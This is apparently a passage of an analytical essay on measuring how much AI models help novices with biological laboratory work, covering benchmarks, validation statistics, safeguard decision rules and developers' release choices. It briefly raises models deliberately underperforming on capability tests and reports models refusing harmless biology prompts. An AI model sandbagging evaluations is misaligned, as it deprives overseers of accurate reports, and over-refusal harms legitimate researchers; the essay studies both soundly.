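SecureBio points out that even after an actual incident, investigators would have to work out whether the person could have succeeded without AI. It guesses that the first offenders would more likely be people who were already nearly capable than complete novices, which would make a model's effect especially hard to isolate.

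Null laboratory results also become outdated faster than positive ones. A reader of SecureBio's essay observed that if one model clearly helps novices, its more capable successor presumably does too. After a null result, however, the next model may be the first to help. The Active Site result was null on its main outcome, so it needs updating more urgently than a positive result would.

SecureBio proposes looking for "correlates of uplift", test scores that reliably track how much a model helps people in the laboratory. The name comes from vaccine research, where scientists use easily measured signs of immunity to estimate how well a vaccine protects people. With a good correlate, evaluators could estimate uplift for each new model without running another trial.

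To find a useful test, researchers could start with the steps where participants failed or succeeded with a model's help. Suppose one model repeatedly lets novices use the wrong plates for their bacteria, while another warns them in time. The test should include that problem and give the second model a higher score. Researchers can then check whether differences in test scores match differences in uplift. Another reader suggested using the Active Site transcripts to ask whether newer models would have made the same mistakes, but warned that this would require many assumptions. The SecureBio and RAND analysis is a step toward this.

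Newer benchmarks built from laboratory records are possible proxies for laboratory capability. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a preprint from the company Gamow Labs, gave agents the records from 20 real decision points and asked them to choose the next experiment. (The benchmark is unrelated to FutureHouse's LAB-Bench.) GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge. An expert might give such a hint without thinking about it, but a novice could not. Each agent tried each task only once, so small differences between the scores mean little.

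In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, which has 100 tasks on interpreting raw data from routine experiments. Raw data include the failed experiments and unclear images that tests based on published figures tend to leave out. Both benchmarks resemble laboratory work more than multiple-choice questions do, but researchers still have to test whether either one predicts uplift.

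### A study that could validate a test

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a written test predicts how much a model helps novices build a plasmid that makes laboratory bacteria glow. Cloning is a better choice for this than cell culture, because fewer people succeed without a model and there is more room to see a difference. The study could run as follows:

1. Choose eight models of very different ability, including some that fail the test.
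2. Test every model with full elicitation, and publish the scores, the pass mark and the predicted success rates before the laboratory work starts.
3. Randomly assign novices to one of the models or to the internet alone, and don't let them switch.
4. Have staff who don't know the assignments judge the plasmids, and record how far each person got.
5. Compare the predictions with the results, then repeat the comparison with models that the study did not use.

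The study should also test each model alone, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. The model would write a complete plan, and a technician would carry it out.

For the comparison in the last step, they propose a regression of the form

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ,

where U is the uplift, each B is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is a weight that researchers estimate from the data. With only eight models, the equation could include one or two benchmarks at most. With eight benchmarks it could fit the results almost perfectly even if none of them had anything to do with laboratory work, and it would then fail on the next model.

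The correlation needed depends on how much error evaluators can accept. For predicting results on one task from another, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest in their main text that the proxy should explain more than 25% of the variation in new data, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.5. In their appendix, they suggest a minimum correlation of 0.25, which would explain only about 6%.

Both standards are too low for a safety decision about a particular model. Suppose novices' success rates vary between models with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Predictions from a test with a correlation of 0.5 would typically be off by about 8.7 points, only slightly better than the 10 points expected without the score. With a correlation of 0.9, the typical error would fall to about 4.4 points. A correlation near 0.9 on new models would therefore be a more reasonable standard for using test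 scores in place of a trial.

Showing such a correlation would require many participants and many models. If 40 novices use each model and about 30% succeed, chance alone moves each success rate by about 7 points, so even a perfect test would show a correlation of only about 0.8. With about 90 novices per model, the correlation would rise to 0.9, but testing eight models and an internet group would require more than 800 people. If a study of eight models found a correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.96, compared with 0.55 to 0.92 for 20 models.

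A high correlation would still not be enough for a rule-out, because a rule-out depends on how often capable models fail the test. A test can track uplift well across most models and still miss one that explains laboratory work clearly but does badly on exam questions. Evaluators would have to decide beforehand how much help makes a model "capable", for example doubling the novices' success rate, and then count how many capable models failed the test. If four of the eight models proved capable and all four had passed, the test's true sensitivity could still be as low as 47%. But a single model that failed the test and clearly helped novices would be strong evidence against using the test for rule-outs, at least with that pass mark.

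The Active Site trial could not provide any of these numbers. It compared participants who had access to a group of models with participants who had none. Those with access switched freely between models, so the trial gives only one estimate of uplift for all the models together, and a correlation needs results from several models with different scores. All of the models had also scored well, so the trial could not show what happens when novices rely on a model that fails the tests. A second trial of the same design with newer models would leave the same gap unless it also included some weak models.

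Researchers could get some of the evidence with less work. One of SecureBio's readers proposed that people write a protocol with or without a model's help, and that a trusted practitioner then carry it out. For the glowing bacteria, one technician could follow protocols from dozens of novices in the time it takes a single novice to learn the methods. This would assess the planning and the choice of materials, where the 2025 models often went wrong in cloning, but not the novices' manual skill. If test scores failed to predict even these results, they would be unlikely to predict what the same novices could do at the bench.

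## Using proxy results in release decisions

Laboratory results are scarce, so developers decide how to release a model mostly by testing the model itself. They have used such tests to argue that a model cannot give dangerous help, that they cannot rule out such help, or that the model is no more dangerous than those people can already download. These conclusions need different evidence, and the same score can support a release under one argument and count against it under another.

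### From "unable" to "cannot be ruled out"

Early models failed the tests, and developers took the failures to rule out laboratory capability. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, did not reach even the company's most conservative thresholds for biological risk, according to Ho and Berg.

By May 2025 Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training, though it did not claim that the model could do so. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the model covers written questions, long virology tasks, red-teaming by experts, and trials in which people made plans with the model's help. After these tests Anthropic applied its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards and described the step as "precautionary and provisional".

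Two months later OpenAI took the same approach with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI treated the model as "High" in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 explains that when a model crosses the threshold on a test meant to rule out a capability, the test only stops being useful for ruling it out. On one set of long virology tasks, a score below 50% supports ruling the capability out, a score above 80% supports ruling it in, and a score in between calls for more evidence. Even a score above 80% doesn't settle the matter, because the chief executive and another senior officer make the final decision from all the evidence. A developer can therefore put a model under strict safeguards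 while believing that it is probably harmless.

### "No worse than what is available"

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) argues for releasing the weights of Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model for programming. Meta compared the model with three open models from 2025: Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b. Meta concluded that Code World Model was unlikely to add to the chemical and biological risk that such models already posed.

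| Test | Code World Model | The three other models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), text questions | 23.8% | 25.7% to 40.7% | 22% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31.2% | 33.2% to 48.1% | 31% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.7% | 38.5% to 47.4% | 33% |
| BioLP-Bench (finding the fatal mistake in a protocol) | 17.7% | 12.5% to 25.0% | not given |
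| WMDP-Bio | 78.1% | 83.2% to 86.4% | not given |
| WMDP-Chem | 64.6% | 65.9% to 76.5% | not given |

Anthropic's threshold on the VCT is the expert average, 22.1%. A model with Code World Model's score would have reached that threshold, so Anthropic could not have used the result for a rule-out. Meta used the same kind of score to support releasing the model's weights publicly. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's version of the test includes images.

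Meta's inference could be correct even if all four models were dangerous, because an attacker who could not get Code World Model would download gpt-oss-120b instead. The inference is also less sensitive than a rule-out to flaws in the test. Leaked answers or missing skills would probably affect every model's score, so some of the error cancels out when the scores are compared.

The argument holds only if the models were tested with equal effort and their scores reflect how useful they would be to an attacker. Meta took some care to test the models equally. It gave every model the same generous output limit, used the settings each developer recommended, and dropped Code World Model's usual system prompt on the written biology questions because the model did better without it. But Meta did not retrain any of the models as an attacker might, assuming that a malicious user would not be an expert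 in developing language models.

Wallace and colleagues had made the opposite assumption for gpt-oss and found that retraining raised its scores a lot. Nobody can tell from Meta's report whether Code World Model would gain more from the same retraining. Qwen3-Coder is also harder to run, with 480 billion parameters, 15 times as many as Code World Model, so an attacker with modest hardware might not regard the two as substitutes.

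### How the comparison drifts

If every developer released only models no better than the best open model, the best open model would never improve. But in practice developers accept models that are "on par", and the tests cannot detect small improvements. For example, Meta used 101 text questions from the VCT. With scores around 25%, two models would have to differ by about 12 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation, or somewhat less if they tended to miss the same questions.

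Suppose the best open model scores 25% on a test, and developers regard anything up to 5 points higher as on par. If each new model scores 5 points higher than the last, the best open model will score 55% after six releases. No developer will have released a model that was clearly more capable than what was available, but an attacker will have a far better assistant than before. The baseline also rises whenever a developer releases a strong model without comparing it to existing ones, and other developers may then release models up to the new level.

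Anthropic warns of this "frog-boiling effect". It uses a set of questions on creative biology to see whether new models are much better than old ones, but does not treat the results as strong evidence for a rule-out, because models can cross an important threshold unnoticed through a series of small improvements. For its ASL-3 threshold, Anthropic compares what people can do with a model's help to what they could do with the tools available in 2023.

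A baseline fixed in 2023 shows how much AI has changed what people can do, including the contribution of models already released. A government needs to know this when deciding whether to strengthen controls on laboratories. But the fixed baseline exaggerates what one developer can prevent by withholding one model, because people already have newer tools than those of 2023. A developer deciding whether to release a model should therefore compare it with current models, provided that somebody also tracks the total change since 2023.

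Anthropic now compares its own models with each other too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 makes a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5. Such a comparison saves work, but any mistake in assessing the stronger model carries over to the weaker one. Anthropic can at least correct the mistake by tightening the safeguards on all the models it hosts, whereas Meta cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

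### Which written tests remain in use

In 2025, Anthropic described the VCT as saturated after Claude Opus 4 passed the expert average. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, because the best score at the time was only 43.8%. Each view makes sense for a different purpose. The test could still distinguish between strong models, but a developer whose threshold was 22.1% could no longer use it to rule anything out.

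By February 2026 Anthropic had dropped the biology tests that no longer helped rule capabilities in or out. It kept the VCT, on which Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%, mostly to compare the model with earlier ones. The harder automated tests, meant to rule out help to well-resourced groups of experts, were also largely saturated. Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's first model to exceed the rule-out threshold on all six of its short computational biology tasks. On the creative biology questions it scored 60.3%, while biologists with PhDs scored 14% on a subset. Anthropic expects that a model that did badly on those questions could not help with creative work on weapons, but it does not know what score should count as a pass. The company relied on partners for all chemical tests.

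OpenAI still uses four written tests. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists ProtocolQA with open-ended answers, TroubleshootingBench, a test of biorisk knowledge and a multiple-response virology test, followed by four tests of biological prediction. GPT-Rosalind-6 is a version of GPT-6 Astra for approved biology organizations that has the same weights but refuses fewer requests.

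Since the weights are identical, the two versions show how much a policy on refusals can change a score. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions on the biorisk knowledge test and Astra refused 29.2%. Without credit for refusals, they scored 78.3% and 63.3%, both below OpenAI's 80% mark for "High" capability. An evaluator who compared these scores might think Astra knew much less biology. When OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, both versions pass.

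After that adjustment, GPT-Rosalind-6 passed three of the four written tests, and OpenAI kept its "High" rating. These tests now confirm a decision that OpenAI already made for earlier models. The open question is whether a model has reached "Critical", the level that concerns helping experts with new threats, and multiple-choice questions do little to answer it.

OpenAI is therefore trying other kinds of tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's descriptions of several. In one, which uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, the model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. In another, by the company Sequitur Research, the model must carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms without human steering. It must design the experiment, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret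 the data. This is much closer to the real task than a quiz, but the simulation assumes an advanced, well-resourced facility. OpenAI has also not yet said what result would concern it, so no score on this test can currently change a release decision.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 "High" in biology and chemistry, like its predecessor. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi notes that it did slightly worse than its predecessor on the tests for that level, and worries that it may have underperformed deliberately. A small drop wouldn't justify lifting the safeguards, because refusals or chance could also explain it.

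### Known weapons and novel weapons

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns giving people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Anthropic treats several models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

For CB-1, the evidence is that the earlier arguments for ruling it out have failed and that experts find the models useful. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's assessment, says Claude Mythos Preview had likely crossed the threshold, in part because it gave specific information that saved even experts substantial time. Help to experts is an imperfect proxy for help to novices, but Anthropic does not need to prove that novices would succeed before it applies safeguards.

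For CB-2, Anthropic relies mainly on evidence from people who tried to use the models for difficult work and did not get good enough results. The trials of Opus 4.6 are an example, though they tested an earlier version of the threshold. In one, 20 molecular biologists with PhDs had up to 20 hours to plan novel biological work. Those with the model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic had said in advance that it would look for a significant difference and for at least some participants who fully succeeded. Experts did not broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed, so Anthropic did not treat the doubled score as crossing the threshold.

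In the other trial, PhD-level experts wrote a long virology protocol, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Protocols written with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, compared with 5.6 for Opus 4.5 and 8.4 for Opus 4. It is hard to tell whether Opus 4.6 was less helpful than Opus 4.5, because its users had three days and the others had four.

Anthropic previously regarded fewer than 4.5 failures as an important warning sign. It lowered this threshold to 1.8 after consulting experts, so a model must now help people write better protocols before it causes concern. None of the three models would have crossed the old threshold, so the change did not affect these decisions. The new threshold is reasonable if any critical failure ruins the work and the user cannot find it, but too lenient if users can test a protocol, see where it fails and ask the model again.

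The threshold has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from a site that tracks company policies, explains that CB-2 used to refer to assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold appears to be higher, since a model could help a competent team a great deal without replacing the best specialist. Evidence that a model falls short of the new threshold may therefore be of little use in judging whether it meets the old one.

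*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, agrees that the model probably has not reached CB-2. But the reviewers think the conclusion depends too heavily on a small number of experts, possibly fewer than ten, with only three assessing chemical weapons. They also suspect that Anthropic did not get the model's best performance on an automated design task. The model could use one million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), worth about $50, while human participants had two to three hours, which the reviewers estimate gave them 2 to 10 times as many resources. They ask Anthropic to show how the score changes with more computation, and to let outsiders check its chemical and biological findings, as it already does for some other risks.

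OpenAI has similar evidence about novel threats from two experts in pandemic science, who tried to draw dangerous ideas from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They found that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into novel threats (quoted in Turner). They used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge, so the result is weaker evidence about what an expert with detailed prompts could get from the model.

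### How much doubt is too much

Whether a developer should add safeguards depends on the chance that the model is capable and on the cost of each possible mistake. Let p be the chance that the model has the capability, L the expected cost of releasing a capable model without safeguards, and S the cost of putting safeguards on a model that did not need them. Safeguards are worth having if

p × L > (1 − p) × S, or equivalently p > 1 / (1 + L/S).

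If missing a danger is 50 times as bad as adding an unneeded safeguard, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The next table applies this threshold to the Bayes example, where the evaluator starts with a 20% chance that the model is capable.

| Evidence | Chance that the model is capable | Are safeguards due? |
|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 20% | Yes |
| Fails the original test | 1.4% | No |
| Fails it, but the evaluator is only 99% sure of each of the five conditions | 2.5% | Yes |
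| Fails it, but capable models have a 5% chance of failing on purpose | 2.6% | Yes |
| Fails a nearly saturated test | 4% | Yes |
| Fails a less sensitive test | 10% | Yes |
| Passes a nearly saturated test | 25% | Yes |

With these numbers, safeguards are needed by default, and only a model's failure on a very good test can remove that need. Saturation is therefore less of a problem for safety than it may seem. When models pass the old tests, the developer no longer has a reason to do without safeguards, and no one has to prove that the models are dangerous. However, even small doubts about the testing, such as being 99% sure of each condition instead of certain, are enough to reverse the decision.

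The ratio of 50 is only an illustration, and a developer should work out its own. L is an expected loss, so it already accounts for the chance that nobody will misuse the model successfully. If a disaster would be a million times as bad as an unneeded safeguard, and releasing a capable model without safeguards would lead to one in 1 of 20,000 cases, L/S is 50. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, L/S would be 100 and the threshold about 1%, so the clean failure at 1.4% would no longer be enough to justify release without safeguards.

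The rule treats each release separately, which suits a developer better than a government. If developers release 50 models, each with an independent 1.4% chance of being capable, there is about an even chance that at least one capable model goes out without safeguards. The rule also assumes that safeguards work. If they prevented only half the harm, the threshold would rise to about 4%. Users can remove most safeguards from a model with open weights, so the choice may be between releasing the weights and keeping them private. Keeping them private gives up more benefit than adding safeguards would, because nobody else can study or adapt the model, but a mistaken release of the weights is also harder to correct.

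### Weak evidence and justified precaution

Ho and Berg concluded in June 2025 that existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They also thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying its stricter safeguards to Opus 4. These views are consistent. The evidence was weak mainly because the tests showed little, and what they did show made the risk plausible. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that a model could enable amateurs to make these weapons would have good reason to take precautions, even with weak evidence of danger.

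Ho and Berg were more critical of how companies reported their tests. In one of Anthropic's planning trials, people using only the internet scored 25%, and the company's threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold improvement. That would be a score of 125%, but Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores. Four of the eight companies Ho and Berg examined (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published no biological risk results. They point out that developers have an incentive to test too little or to report low risk, because a finding of danger creates extra work. Outsiders therefore have reason to want independent tests even when a developer's conclusion seems right.

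Sceptics object that the hardest parts of making a weapon are physical. Ho and Berg quote Norwood (2025), who argues that nobody can avoid repeated testing in the real world and calls the move to physical work "a significant pinch point". Models had only a small effect in Active Site's laboratory trial, which gives this view some support. Such barriers lower L but don't change the chance that a model can give good advice. If they stopped nine in ten of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, L/S would fall from 50 to 5 and the threshold would rise to about 17%. A sceptic could then reasonably do without safeguards for the model at 10%, but the model at 25%, which passed a nearly saturated test, would still need them.

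Physical barriers do less to stop the many people who already have laboratory training and access to equipment. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced it had blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development". This does not show that the scientists intended harm or would have succeeded, but a developer that relies on the difficulty of hands-on laboratory work has to consider people who can already do it. The developer also depends on barriers it doesn't control, such as the rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which the United States has recently tightened.

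The researcher Luca Righetti made a different criticism in 2024, when models were still failing many of the tests. He worried that developers would keep replacing passed tests with harder ones. Perhaps by 2025 or 2026, models would match experts on every available test, but decision-makers would still find the evidence too weak to justify costly action. If the models were dangerous by then, there would be no agreed test to show it.

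He proposed working backward from a test convincing enough to justify very costly measures. Non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with AI mentors and half with only the internet. Each would have $50,000, a secure space set up like a garage laboratory and perhaps three months. They would have to find the protocol, buy the equipment and learn the techniques themselves. Even then, people would need to agree beforehand on what success rate would be alarming, such as 5% or 50%.

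Righetti was largely right about the tests. Models have passed most of them, and developers are still looking for replacements. He was too pessimistic about moderate precautions, which Anthropic and OpenAI adopted in 2025 without proof of danger. His argument remains strong for more drastic decisions, such as permanently withholding a model or stopping development, because a developer or government that imposes such measures on everyone will have to justify them. A test's failure to rule out danger may justify adding a filter, but it is weak grounds for a ban. Active Site's trial came closer to his proposal than any earlier study, but the organizers supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had agreed in advance which results should trigger which measures.

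A reader of Righetti's essay raised the possibility that most people would succeed both with and without the model. That result would be frightening, but safeguards on the model would do little to reduce the risk. The right response would be tighter control of materials and equipment.

### Needless restriction of legitimate research

Safeguards also stop people who mean no harm. A filter that reacts to words such as "virus" or "antibiotic resistance" may block a vaccine researcher, or a student asking why their bacteria will not glow. These losses are part of S, and they are easy to overlook because people rarely report experiments that took longer or never happened.

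SecureBio measures them with BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts written by experts with PhDs. BioTIER divides biology into a narrow set of topics that models should not help with, dual-use research that should be open to verified researchers, and harmless biology that should be open to everyone. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that one Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the harmless prompts in October 2026, but 57% in early November. Most other models changed little over the month. The jump suggests that the developer could relax at least some of its restrictions, and that a figure published at release may soon be out of date.

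Overblocking makes safeguards harder to justify in borderline cases. If it doubled S, the ratio in the decision rule would fall from 50 to 25 and the threshold would rise to about 4%. The two doubtful failures in the table, at 2.5% and 2.6%, would then no longer justify safeguards. A more precise filter lowers the threshold, because safeguards that hinder researchers less are worth adopting at a lower level of suspicion.

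Developers can also give different users different access. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind-6 only to organizations that show a legitimate purpose in the life sciences, a credible use and control over who can use the model. According to Infobae, customers must have qualified people review the model's results before using them in experiments, publications or important decisions. OpenAI rates the model "High" in biology, as it does GPT-6 Astra, so it is not justifying the wider access by claiming that the model is weak. The arrangement helps researchers whose employers can pass the checks more than it helps independent researchers or school classes, who still depend on how well the ordinary version distinguishes harmless questions from dangerous ones.
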